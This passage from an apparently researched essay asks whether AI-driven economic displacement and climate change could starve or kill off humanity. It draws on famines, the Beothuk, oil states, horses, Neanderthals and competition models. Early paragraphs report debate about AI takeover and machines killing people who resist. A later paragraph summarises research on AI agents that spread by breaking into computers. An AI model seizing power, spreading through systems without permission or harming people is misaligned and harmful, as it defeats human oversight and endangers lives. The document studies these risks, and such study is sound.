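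Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that climate damage from rapid industrialization was a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. He considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A competitor that delayed by a few days could lose a large part of its share, even though machines as a group would lose almost nothing. Soares doubted that such conflicts would last long, because he expected a single system to gain a decisive advantage.

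Competition could also remove any concern AI systems have for people. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, one contributor thinks very small amounts of caring are especially likely to disappear if AI systems keep building more competitive successors. The contributor expects superintelligent systems to learn to coordinate eventually, but perhaps only after many generations.

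If AI systems obey their owners, the outcome depends on the owners' motives. Hunger and food aid today offer some evidence of how far people will go to save others. The world grows enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people are undernourished, mainly because of poverty and war. But food aid prevents many deaths from famine, and the governments and charities that pay for it mostly get nothing in return. For everyone without property to starve in a much richer economy, the owners would have to be far less generous than rich countries are today, or unable to control what their machines did.

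In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin, like Jedlička, thinks people would fight back unless they had lost all their power almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance could make people's land not worth taking, but it might also give a machine economy a reason to kill people that it didn't have before, such as stopping attacks on its power stations.

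## Historical precedents among people, states and species

Physical limits do not determine how people with plenty would treat people they no longer needed. History offers some evidence, though none from an economy run by machines. The case most like the economic models is a famine during a boom.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

Bengal, a province of British India, had about 60 million people in 1943. The official inquiry estimated that about 1.5 million of them died in that year's famine and the epidemics that followed, while others estimated about 3 million. The inquiry blamed a shortage of rice. A cyclone and a fungus had damaged the main crop, and Japan had conquered Burma, which used to send rice to Bengal.

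In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a food shortage could not explain the deaths in the Bengal famine of 1943. By his figures, the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine.

Sen's own explanation, entitlement theory, starts from what each person can legally get hold of. A person's entitlement consists of everything she could obtain by growing it, working for it, trading for it or claiming it from the state. If no combination within her reach contains enough food, she starves, however full the shops are. For someone who lives by selling a single thing, Sen uses a short formula:

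F = q × p / f

The most food a person can get by selling something is F = qp/f, where q is how much she sells, p is its price and f is the price of food. A labourer sells days of work, so F falls if she finds less work, the daily wage drops or food prices rise. These effects multiply, so if her days of work and daily wage both halve while the price of food doubles, she can get only an eighth as much food. Displacement would lower q and p, and competition for land would raise f.

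In Bengal most of the damage came from f. Between December 1941 and May 1943, the daily wage of an unskilled man in Birbhum district rose by 35%, but the price of rice rose more than fivefold. A day's pay used to buy about 2.4 kilograms of rice. Now it bought 0.6 kilograms, roughly what one adult needs, with nothing left for a family or for days without work. Many people who sold other things did no better:

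| What people sold in Birbhum | Rice it bought in May 1943 (December 1941 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Bamboo umbrellas | 43 |
| Fish | 27 |
| A day's unskilled labour | 24 |
| Milk | 21 |
| Haircuts | 18 |

People who grew rice depended much less on these prices. Between January 1943 and May 1944, about 10% of fishing families and 5% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with just over 1% of peasants and sharecroppers.

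Rice became expensive partly because Bengal was booming. The government was building for the war on an unprecedented scale and paid for much of it by printing money. People who earned that money could pay more for rice, while farm wages lagged behind. Farmers and traders then held rice back, hoping prices would rise further. Sen calls the result a "boom famine". Something similar happens in Korinek's model, but there machines, rather than a war economy, outbid the poor.

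The authorities made sure to feed the workers they needed. Calcutta's factories produced more than half of India's war supplies, and schemes run by employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million of the city's workers and their dependants. Landless labourers from the countryside had no such guarantee, and some walked to Calcutta and died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was protecting. Sen stresses that this was entirely legal, because the law upheld the owners' right to the food.

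### How much rice was there?

Historians still disagree about the size of the harvest. Mark Tauger, a historian at West Virginia University, objected in a 2011 letter to *The New York Review of Books* that Sen had relied mainly on crop forecasts. The fungus of 1942 was exceptionally virulent, none of the common rice varieties could resist it, and the weather helped it spread all over Bengal. Tauger therefore believes that the crop failed badly and that this drove up prices.

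Sen replied that the crop measurements behind this claim came from two research stations, in two of Bengal's 27 districts, and that he had used the inquiry's corrected figures. He also cited a later study by George Blyn, which put the yield per acre in 1942–43 above that of 1940–41. Sen is right that measurements from two stations can't establish the harvest of a whole province. But the inquiry's corrections mainly changed the area under rice. Its yield figures were still officials' estimates of how the year's crop compared with a normal one, so Tauger's doubts about them are reasonable.

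Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, argues that if speculators had hoarded enough rice to cause the Bengal famine, somebody should have found it. In August 1943, officials and police spent two days searching about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, and found practically no hoards. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, though nobody can now establish its size, and that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime.

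He puts most of the blame on wartime priorities. The war cabinet in London knew about the shortage but decided it could not spare the ships to relieve it. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right in saying that starving Bengalis mattered less to the war effort than starving Greeks.

Ó Gráda's statistics still support part of Sen's theory. In a comparison of 24 districts, the fall in farm output explained very little about where the most people died. On either account, the victims had little to exchange for food, and the people who could have helped them had other priorities. This is fairly strong evidence that a government can let useful workers eat while others starve nearby.

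The Bengal famine is weaker evidence about a machine economy because Bengal was so poor. Even in a normal year, its rice supplied less than 2,000 calories a day per adult man or equivalent, so a moderate loss was enough to kill, whereas a very rich economy would have plenty to spare. The famine was also temporary. A good harvest came in at the end of 1943, prices fell and farmers needed labourers again. If machines had taken over the farm work, wages might not have recovered.

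Sen has also argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, since voters and newspapers can punish a government that lets people starve. Bengal had an elected assembly, but censors restricted its newspapers, and the people who controlled the ships answered to voters in Britain. The protection that voting and a free press provide doesn't depend on wages, so it could continue after people lost their wages, as long as votes still counted.

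The famine did lasting harm to people who had owned land. Almost 23% of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land, and the province recorded 1.7 million land transfers in 1943. A family that survived by selling its field had to buy its food the next time prices rose. Korinek and Stiglitz's ban on selling land would prevent such sales, but a starving family might prefer to sell its field to buy food.

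### The Beothuk of Newfoundland

The Beothuk of the island of Newfoundland permanently lost their food supply. They probably numbered fewer than 2,000 when Europeans first met them, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Beothuk extinction*. They depended largely on caribou in the interior in winter, and on fish and marine mammals along the coast in the warmer months. European fishing crews and settlers gradually took over the coast.

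Records of Beothuk numbers are rough. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Disappearance of the Beothuk* gives about 350 people in 1768 and 72 in 1811, a loss of between 3% and 4% a year. By 1823 only a dozen or so were left, according to the Indigenous news publisher AMMSA, so the decline had sped up to around 14% a year. That year settlers captured a young woman named Shanawdithit, whose drawings and conversation provided much of what historians know about these decades. She died of tuberculosis in St John's on 6 June 1829, and later writers called her the last of the Beothuk.

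Hunger, disease and violence all played a part, and the evidence doesn't allow a precise division between them.

- **Hunger:** The loss of the coast forced the Beothuk to live all year on what the interior could provide. They built caribou fences and storehouses, which suggests a determined effort to adapt, but it wasn't enough. A researcher quoted in Hakai Magazine's *Trial by Fire* considers the loss of their livelihood the decisive cause.
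- **Disease:** Tuberculosis was probably the worst of the European diseases, and some Beothuk may also have caught measles or smallpox. Marshall (1981), in *Disease as a Factor in the Demise of the Beothuck Indians*, considers these diseases and plague in light of how often the Beothuk met Europeans and each other. Nobody knows how many died of each.
- **Violence:** Settlers and Beothuk killed each other on a number of occasions. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador thinks these deaths cannot account for such a sudden decline, whereas the Dictionary of Canadian Biography gives disease and violence as the two causes.

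These causes also made each other worse. Hungry people die more easily of tuberculosis, and fear of being shot kept the Beothuk away from the shore where the food was. Saltscapes' *The Beothuks of Newfoundland disappeared* describes a European crew that arrived at a place arranged for friendly trade without knowing about the arrangement. The crew fired a cannon at the Beothuk waiting there, who fled into the woods.

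According to Saltscapes, the Beothuk disappeared partly because they had nothing that the settlers wanted. Elsewhere in North America, European traders needed Indigenous trappers for furs, so they had a reason to keep them alive and on good terms. In Newfoundland, Europeans came for fish, which they could catch themselves. The Beothuk also had less need to trade, because they could pick up nails and other iron at fishing stations that stood empty in winter. From 1769, British governors forbade settlers to kill the Beothuk but had little power to enforce this in remote bays.

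The settlers' indifference is the closest parallel to a machine economy. The Beothuk met a version of every condition for extinction except, perhaps, the last. They ended as a society, but some of their descendants may well be alive. Hakai Magazine reports that some survivors quietly joined neighbouring Indigenous peoples, and people living today claim Beothuk ancestry. The geneticist Steven Carr reported in 2020 that maternal lineages found in Beothuk remains also occur in living people. Those people may descend from the Beothuk, but they could also share a maternal lineage with them through a much older common ancestor.

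Survivors could join other peoples, which would be impossible if the same thing happened to everyone at once. However, machines don't spread tuberculosis, and 350 people on one island were far more vulnerable than billions spread over every continent.

### States that live on oil

The Beothuk had no way to make a government protect them. Citizens usually have one, partly because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that gets most of its revenue from oil needs its taxpayers much less.

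In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in a similar position. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, summarises how they expect it to happen. Companies first replace their most junior staff with AI. As the systems become more reliable, companies replace the next level up, and then the managers, who cannot keep pace with the machines they supervise. Finally, the board replaces the top executives. Rulers and owners then get their income from machines, and everyone else loses the bargaining power that used to protect their political rights.

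Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to have autocratic governments and neglected populations. In Equatorial Guinea, an extreme example, oil made average income one of the highest in sub-Saharan Africa, yet in 2006 about three-quarters of the population lived below the national poverty line.

Political scientists disagree about how general the pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed resource-rich countries over more than a century and found that oil did not usually make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil has had that effect since about 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. That would fit the intelligence curse quite well, because that argument depends on whether the money goes directly to the rulers.

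Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund now worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive large revenues that few people worked for. But most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the state still depends on them as nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if the state needed none of them.

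The Gulf states are more informative because the link between usefulness and treatment is nearly reversed there. In Qatar, about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few rights. The citizens could stop working without bringing the economy to a halt, and they have very little political power. Yet the state gives them free schooling, free health care and secure public jobs, and charges them no income tax. On this evidence, people whose work isn't needed can live very well if they belong to a group that the rulers recognise as their own.

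Fear is probably part of the rulers' motive. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's government announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. If loyal machines could put down any revolt, rulers would no longer have this reason to spend. Family ties, religion and the wish to be respected might still motivate them, but it's hard to know how much of the spending would continue for those reasons.

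No oil state has starved its people to extinction. Equatorial Guinea's population has more than doubled since 2000 despite government neglect. In Venezuela, where the economy shrank by around three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, many people went hungry and nearly 8 million left. They could leave because other countries had food and wanted workers. If machines ran the economy worldwide, people might have no such country to move to.

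The record of oil states also looks more reassuring than it should, because oil wells take up hardly any land and do not add to demand for crops. Rulers of an oil state can neglect their people, but they have little to gain from taking the farmland those people depend on. These cases can therefore help show whether the owners of machines would provide for people, but not whether machines would compete with people for food.

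### Working horses in the United States

Horses are a purer example of workers whose labour lost its value than the citizens of oil states, because those citizens can protest, while horses had no influence over the people who fed them.

Machines at first increased the demand for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew roughly sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways spread across the country. Trains carried goods between towns, but horses had to haul them to and from the station. This resembles the early phase of Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation makes the remaining work more valuable.

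Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work. The number of horses and mules fell from a peak of about 26 million around the First World War to about 3 million in 1960. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Barnett predicts much the same for human wages.

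Horses were expensive to feed. Around 1915, American horses and mules ate the produce of some 90 million acres, about a quarter of the country's cropland, or three to four acres per animal. The machines that replaced them ran on oil and didn't need this land, so farmers used it to grow other products for people.

The number of horses fell by an average of about 5% a year, which hardly required violence or hostility toward them. Many were slaughtered, but owners could have reduced the numbers almost as fast by letting old horses die and breeding fewer foals.

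Horse numbers later partly recovered because people enjoyed riding and keeping them. The American Horse Council, an industry association, estimated 9.2 million horses in 2005 and about 6.6 million in 2023. These surveys don't count exactly the same animals as the old farm censuses, but today's total is probably around a quarter of the peak. Horses have become a luxury, and a rich country can afford several million of them. This supports the view that even a little affection for a species can sustain a large population in a wealthy economy.

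This view isn't very comforting, though, because owners decide how many horses to keep and which ones. They preferred riding horses, and several breeds of heavy workhorse became rare. If people were in the same position, someone else would decide how many of them to keep.

The comparison with horses fails where people can act for themselves. A horse can't own its pasture, go to court or choose whether to have foals. People start with nearly all the world's property and political power, and they would need to lose both before they were as dependent as horses. Unlike horses, people also design the machines that could displace them, and they can still decide what kind to build.

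### When two species need the same food

Unlike horses, which depended on their owners' decisions, wild species compete without owners. Biologists use the competitive exclusion principle to explain when one of them must disappear.

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with a shared food supply. One of them, *Paramecium caudatum*, died out. Gause's competitive exclusion principle holds that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. *Symbology from set theory applied to ecological systems* lists the conditions under which this holds: the resource doesn't change, there is no migration, neither species mutates, and the two do not divide the resource between them.

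The usual mathematical version is a pair of equations by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Applied to people (H) and machines (M), they are:

dH/dt = rₕH × (1 − (H + aM) / Kₕ)

dM/dt = rₘM × (1 − (M + bH) / Kₘ)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Kₕ is the number of people the world could support without machines, and Kₘ is the number of machines it could support without people. Each r is the rate at which a population grows when resources are plentiful. The number a measures how much of people's resources one machine takes. If a is 0.05, twenty machines use as much of what people need as one extra person would. Likewise, b measures how much of the machines' resources one person takes.

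To find out whether both can survive, suppose that machines have reached their maximum, Kₘ, and only a handful of people are left. H is then close to zero, and the first equation gives a growth rate per person of rₕ(1 − aKₘ / Kₕ). The handful increases only if aKₘ is less than Kₕ. By the same reasoning, a few machines can spread through a world full of people only if bKₕ is less than Kₘ. The two coexist stably if both conditions hold:

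aKₘ < Kₕ and bKₕ < Kₘ

If only one condition holds, the population that passes its test eliminates the other. If neither holds, the winner depends on the starting numbers.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the world could support 10 billion people without machines and b is 0.1.

| Machines the world could support | a | People who survive in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 5 billion |
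| 300 billion | 0.05 | None |
| 300 billion | 0.01 | 7 billion |
| 1,200 billion | 0.01 | None |

People survive if machines take little of what they need, but even a small overlap does not protect them if there are enough machines. The corresponding exception in Korinek's model is stricter. Machine productivity there grows without end, and machines must have no use at all for what people need. In a finite world, it may be enough for machines to have hardly any use for it. A law that kept machines off farmland would lower the overlap, a, and a limit on the number of machines would lower Kₘ.

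Neither condition includes the growth rates rₕ and rₘ, so machines that can copy themselves in a day would win sooner than machines that take a year, but the final outcome would be the same. That result depends on everyone meeting everyone else. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, Stevenson (2022) simulated two species with different growth rates that moved around in search of the same replenishing food. The species could coexist only in narrow ranges of conditions.

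The equations leave out almost everything economists care about. People and machines would trade, and machines can make fertiliser, which raises the number of people the world can support. The equations treat a as fixed by nature, but it would depend on prices, laws and what the machines were built to do. Even in nature, many species of plankton share a few resources without the weaker ones disappearing.

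Adding detail to a simple model of competition can change who wins. Kuperman and Wio, in *Competition Among Companies*, model firms that compete for the same wealth, and in the simplest version they find a kind of competitive exclusion. But once they include differences in efficiency, or competition within a company, a firm that looked strong can turn out to be the weak one. If rival groups of machines got in each other's way, they might likewise threaten people less than their abilities suggested.

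The chemist Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, expects people and AI to end up in separate niches, like grass above the treeline and forest below it. AI systems would find better energy sources in space and might leave most of the Earth to people. Bardi thinks the present competition for land is temporary. In the equations, the competition term a would eventually fall towards zero, but people would have to survive until then.

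Such a model is not a reliable way to predict a date or a number of survivors. The textbook *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) warns that models of a single species can be badly wrong because they leave out its interactions with others, as happened with estimates of the safe catch of cod in 1992. Adding more species can make the model chaotic and credible forecasts nearly impossible.

A more modest use is to work out what to measure. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and discusses the method's limits and what it could add to AI governance. Such indicators could give warning without a forecast of the whole course of events. They would still depend on the models behind them, and there is no past case of AI displacing a human population that could be used to check whether a given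 value signals danger.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents that spread by breaking into computers. Successful attacks add agents, and defenders remove them. If each agent works alone, the population grows only when individual agents are capable enough. If agents work together, they can also multiply faster than defenders remove them once the population passes a critical size, even if no single agent has improved. The paper recommends deploying agents in gradually larger groups and testing each time how much more the group can do. Such a threshold might also matter for displacement, since machine industries may be harmless to people until there are enough of them to supply each other. But the model describes agents that take over computers without permission, not robots that companies choose to buy.

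### The Neanderthals

The extinction of the Neanderthals is the closest precedent for the extinction of humanity, because they were human in the broad sense. They lived across Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe. Researchers have used mathematical models of competitive exclusion to study their disappearance since at least the 1990s.

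In 2020, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann compared the main explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction. He built a computer model in which Neanderthals and modern humans moved across a map, reproduced, interbred and competed for food while the climate changed, and he varied the strength of each factor. Sudden climate swings, many of which Neanderthals had survived before, were not enough to make them disappear everywhere, and neither was interbreeding. The model matched the archaeological record only when modern humans were considerably better at getting food from a harsh landscape.

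This is good but indirect evidence that competition could have been decisive. Timmermann did not measure how well either group hunted. He inferred the advantage because the model required it, and another model might not.

Two later studies have questioned the result. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2022) reconstructed plant growth and grazing animal numbers in Spain and Portugal. In the north, Neanderthals disappeared as the supply of prey fell sharply, and modern humans arrived when it had recovered. Climate may therefore have wiped out some groups before modern humans reached them. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) argued that repeated small arrivals of modern humans could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA through interbreeding within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if modern humans had no advantage in finding food. Most people with ancestry outside Africa still get about 2% of their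 DNA from Neanderthals.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the balance may have varied from place to place. If absorption was important, the comparison with AI is much weaker, because people cannot have children with machines. If competition was important, one worrying part of the comparison is that Neanderthals died out even though they lived in very different landscapes, from Spain to Siberia.

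However, estimates of the total number of Neanderthals range from only several thousand to some tens of thousands, mostly in small, isolated groups, and populations that small can die out from inbreeding or bad luck alone. Modern humans also needed the same animals and shelter as Neanderthals, whereas machines do not need food itself. Neanderthals also did not create their competitors, had no agreement with them about who owned the land, and had no way to foresee what was coming.

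No large, widespread population of modern humans has vanished because others took its resources. The nearest case is the Americas after 1492, where epidemics, war, forced labour and hunger killed perhaps 90% of the population in little more than a century. Many small peoples disappeared, but Indigenous peoples still live across both continents. However, their conquerors often wanted them as workers, converts or trading partners, and humans might not have such roles in an economy run by machines.

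## Climate research on scarcity and collapse

Climate change could make food and habitable land scarcer in the same decades that machines take over people's work. Climate research describes several ways warming could kill enormous numbers of people, but offers little support for the idea that warming alone would kill everyone. The danger could be greater if people had also lost their wages and influence over governments.

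### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask whether climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or even extinction. They call the topic dangerously underexplored, and the closest earlier attempts they found to study it were popular science books. They propose a research agenda but don't estimate the probability of either outcome.

"Climate Endgame" distinguishes extinction from two smaller disasters. Global decimation is the loss of at least 10% of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. Global catastrophe involves the same disruption but a 25% loss of population. A loss that large today would mean about 2 billion deaths, far more than in any past disaster, and would leave roughly as many people alive as in 2000.

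Kemp and colleagues expect most deaths to come from famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne diseases. They worry less about any one of these than about chains of events, such as a cyclone that destroys the power grid just before a deadly heatwave. They also argue that a damaged climate could prevent recovery from another catastrophe, such as nuclear war. This may be the most important point for extinction, because survivors who cannot rebuild their numbers may eventually die out.

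Under one projection, around 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with 30 million today. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, object that the underlying scenario assumes the world still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They consider warming of 2.1–3.5°C more plausible, with damage of about 2–15% of world output in 2100. Even in the most pessimistic economic scenario they cite, income per person more than doubles in most countries. They add that exaggerated fears can do harm, citing China's one-child policy, which followed mistaken predictions of catastrophic overpopulation.

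Kemp and colleagues replied that counting how often reports mention high-emissions scenarios is a poor measure of how well researchers have studied catastrophe. Most modelling also stops at 2100, although warming may continue after that. They would like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, to produce a special report on catastrophic climate change, but they conceded in another reply that its consensus decision-making is poorly suited to extreme risks.

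Burgess and colleagues seem to be right about emissions, since the newest projections fall within their range. But rising average income is little reassurance to people who live on wages if machines do most of the work.

### Warming by 2100

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that current policies lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C. If governments kept every promise they have made, the figure would be 1.9°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C with present pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Even on the most ambitious path UNEP considers, warming peaks at around 1.7–1.8°C mid-century, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

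Many of the most alarming projections are for 4°C of warming, which now looks unlikely this century unless emissions rise sharply or the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than in most models. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the warming would be above 4.5°C.

### Harvests

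*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* uses the yields of six staple crops in 12,658 regions to estimate how warming affects food production. Each additional degree lowers production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. The estimate accounts for how farmers respond when the weather changes, such as by planting earlier or switching varieties. With high emissions, adaptation and rising incomes offset about a third of the losses by the end of the century. Some of the largest losses are in rich farming regions such as the American Midwest, while losses for rice are small.

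Warming was about 1.3°C in 2024, so reaching 2.7°C would cut the world's food supply by roughly 170 kilocalories per person per day. That supply is now around 3,000, well above what an average person needs. A loss of this size could kill many people by making food too expensive for them, but there would still be enough food for everyone.

Single bad years are more dangerous than the gradual decline. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of the four largest maize-producing regions all losing more than 10% of their harvest in the same year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Trade can make up for a failed harvest in one country, but less easily when harvests fail in several large exporters at once. A small group of major producers, including the United States, Brazil, Argentina, China and India, grows 56% of the world's maize and 73% of its soya.

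Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026), in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, used climate models to look for years in which the area of the world's maize land in drought exceeds the previous record by at least 5%. They estimate the chance of at least one such year by 2099 at 52% with intermediate emissions (32–80% across models) and 60% with high emissions (32–100%). Most of these years combine fairly ordinary droughts in several regions. Argentina, China and India dry out little or not at all in the models, so they could help supply other countries. The models track soil moisture, not harvests, which also depend on irrigation and heat.

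Even if warming were firmly limited, food supplies would remain very uncertain. Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, compared 42 models of a world at 2°C. The share of years with drought in the main farming regions, 20% before industrialisation, rises to more than 70% in some models and stays the same in others. Ten models give a worse result at 2°C than the average model does at 4°C. Bevacqua and colleagues call for checks on whether those ten are physically plausible. If they are, famines could be much worse than the averages suggest, though even drought in most years would fall far short of ending harvests everywhere.

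### Heat and humidity

A person cools down mainly by sweating, and sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. Foster, Meade and Matthews (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, give the example of someone doing heavy work in the shade at 40°C. To keep a stable body temperature, the worker has to lose 269 watts of heat per square metre of skin through evaporation. If the air is too humid for that, body temperature keeps rising until the worker stops, cools down or dies.

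Wet-bulb temperature, the reading from a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth, reflects both heat and humidity. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a person resting in the shade cannot lose enough heat. For moderate work, the limit may be closer to 30–31°C.

Up to 3 billion people could encounter heat beyond the body's ability to cope by 2100 if the world warmed by 4°C, according to Foster and colleagues. People may survive such heat in air-conditioned buildings, but ordinary heat already kills those whose hearts or kidneys cannot take the strain. *Reclassifying lethal heat* found that no past lethal heatwave had a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C and that more than half were below 25°C. Climate Action Tracker reports that heat killed more than 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026.

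Foster and colleagues conclude that the only universally effective protection is to cool the surroundings or move somewhere cooler. Electric fans can make things worse when the air is above about 35°C. Survival in the hottest cities would therefore depend on electricity, and people without an income would need someone else to pay for it. Heat could make parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf deadly for the poor while leaving Scotland, Patagonia and the Tibetan plateau comfortable or cold.

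### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which some part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Thawing Arctic soil, for example, releases greenhouse gases that cause more thawing. Ripple and colleagues (2026) warn in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* that the longer warming stays above 1.5°C and the higher it goes, the greater the risk that such feedbacks keep the planet warming even after people cut emissions. Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* puts the resulting long-term temperature at about 5°C above the pre-industrial level.

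Scientists know much less about when this might happen. In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north and help keep Europe mild. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that these currents will weaken. But direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which is too short to separate human influence from natural variation. The experts also agreed that statistical warning signs of an approaching collapse are not yet reliable enough to use.

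The most extreme possibility in *Climate Endgame* is the loss of low clouds over the oceans. In one simulation, these clouds break up at a very high concentration of carbon dioxide, which adds about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues describe such effects as largely speculative. Extreme warming could end farming in most places where people now live, and billions might die.

Even so, some places would probably remain habitable. Under the IPCC's worst scenarios, temperatures would return to those of about 50 million years ago, when forests grew near the poles and mammals, including early primates, were widespread. The warming would happen within two centuries instead of over many thousands of years, which makes mass death much more likely, but some people could still survive near the poles.

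### When people have also lost their wages

The combined danger is easiest to assess one step at a time. Economists have studied the first step, the effect of poor harvests on food prices, well. The American rule requiring ethanol in petrol diverted about 5% of the calories in the world's four main staple crops from food to fuel, and Roberts and Schlenker (2013) estimated that it raised the prices of those crops by 20–30%. Prices rise so much because people cut back on almost everything else before they eat less. Governments can raise world prices further by banning exports, as several did when rice prices soared in 2008.

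People without wages then cannot pay the higher prices. Suppose a family's wages would buy three times the food it needs. If food prices rise by 30%, the family can still buy 2.3 times what it needs. If automation instead cuts its wages by two-thirds, it can buy exactly enough food, with no money left for anything else. If both happen, it can buy only 77% of the food it needs, so a family that could survive either shock alone starves. This argument applies Sen's explanation of the Bengal famine to a new cause, but nobody has yet observed a famine in which automation had destroyed people's wages.

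The next step is the conjecture that a government will do less to feed people it no longer needs. Colonial Bengal is evidence for this and the Gulf states are evidence against it, but neither case involves a government that machines could sustain. Kemp and colleagues also find that the places they expect to become extremely hot overlap strikingly with today's most fragile states. People there may need help from foreign governments, which often have little to gain from helping even now.

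Migration and conflict could also weaken the institutions that might have shared out income. The World Bank's *Groundswell* (2021) projects that climate change could cause between 44 million and 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. The link between climate and war is weaker. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), by Mach, Kraan and colleagues, a panel of experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. The panel thought that poverty and weak government mattered much more. If displacement made people poorer and governments weaker, it might therefore do more to cause wars than the warming itself, though this is an untested inference from the panel's ranking.

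Climate change could also harm people whom displacement would spare, such as families that eat what they grow. With very high emissions, crop yields in the poorest regions fall by 28%, and losses of cassava, which many of these families live on, reach 40% in sub-Saharan Africa. This makes the fifth condition for extinction, that no group survives anywhere, somewhat easier to meet. But a 40% loss still leaves more than half the crop, and farmers in cooler places would lose less.

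### What a richer economy could do about it

If AI makes the economy grow much faster, adapting to climate change will be far easier to afford. Damage equal to 15% of output, the top of the range that Burgess and colleagues give, would cancel less than two years of growth at 10% a year. Poor countries lack air conditioning, sea walls, irrigation and grain stores mostly because they can't afford them. Robots could also work in fields that are too hot for people, which would protect the harvest and farm workers' health, but not their wages.

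Factories can make food without farmland. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen, carbon dioxide and a few nutrients, and solar power can supply the hydrogen by splitting water. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021) calculated that a hectare of solar panels could produce at least twice as many calories this way as a hectare of any staple crop, and more than ten times as much protein. The technology already produces protein, but only on a small scale and at a high price.

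Food made with electricity could matter a great deal if competition from solar panels ever raised the cost of the land that feeds one person on wheat to about $1,600 a year. If a tenth of the panels' electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take about 9 megawatt-hours a year. That would cost around $260 at $30 a megawatt-hour, plus the cost of the equipment. Electric food would therefore limit how expensive it could become to keep someone alive. People with no income at all still couldn't afford it, and they would depend on the machine economy for every meal.

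A rich economy could also cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Kemp and colleagues think the largest danger is termination shock, the abrupt warming that would follow if the spraying stopped. People who had lost control of the economy would depend on whoever ran the aircraft to continue the spraying.

### AI's own emissions

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that generating electricity for all data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is around 0.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, which were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The agency expected the data centre figure to reach 300 million tonnes in 2035, or up to 500 million if AI spread very fast. It also estimated that wide adoption of existing AI uses, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could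 avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by then, but it saw nothing that would ensure such adoption.

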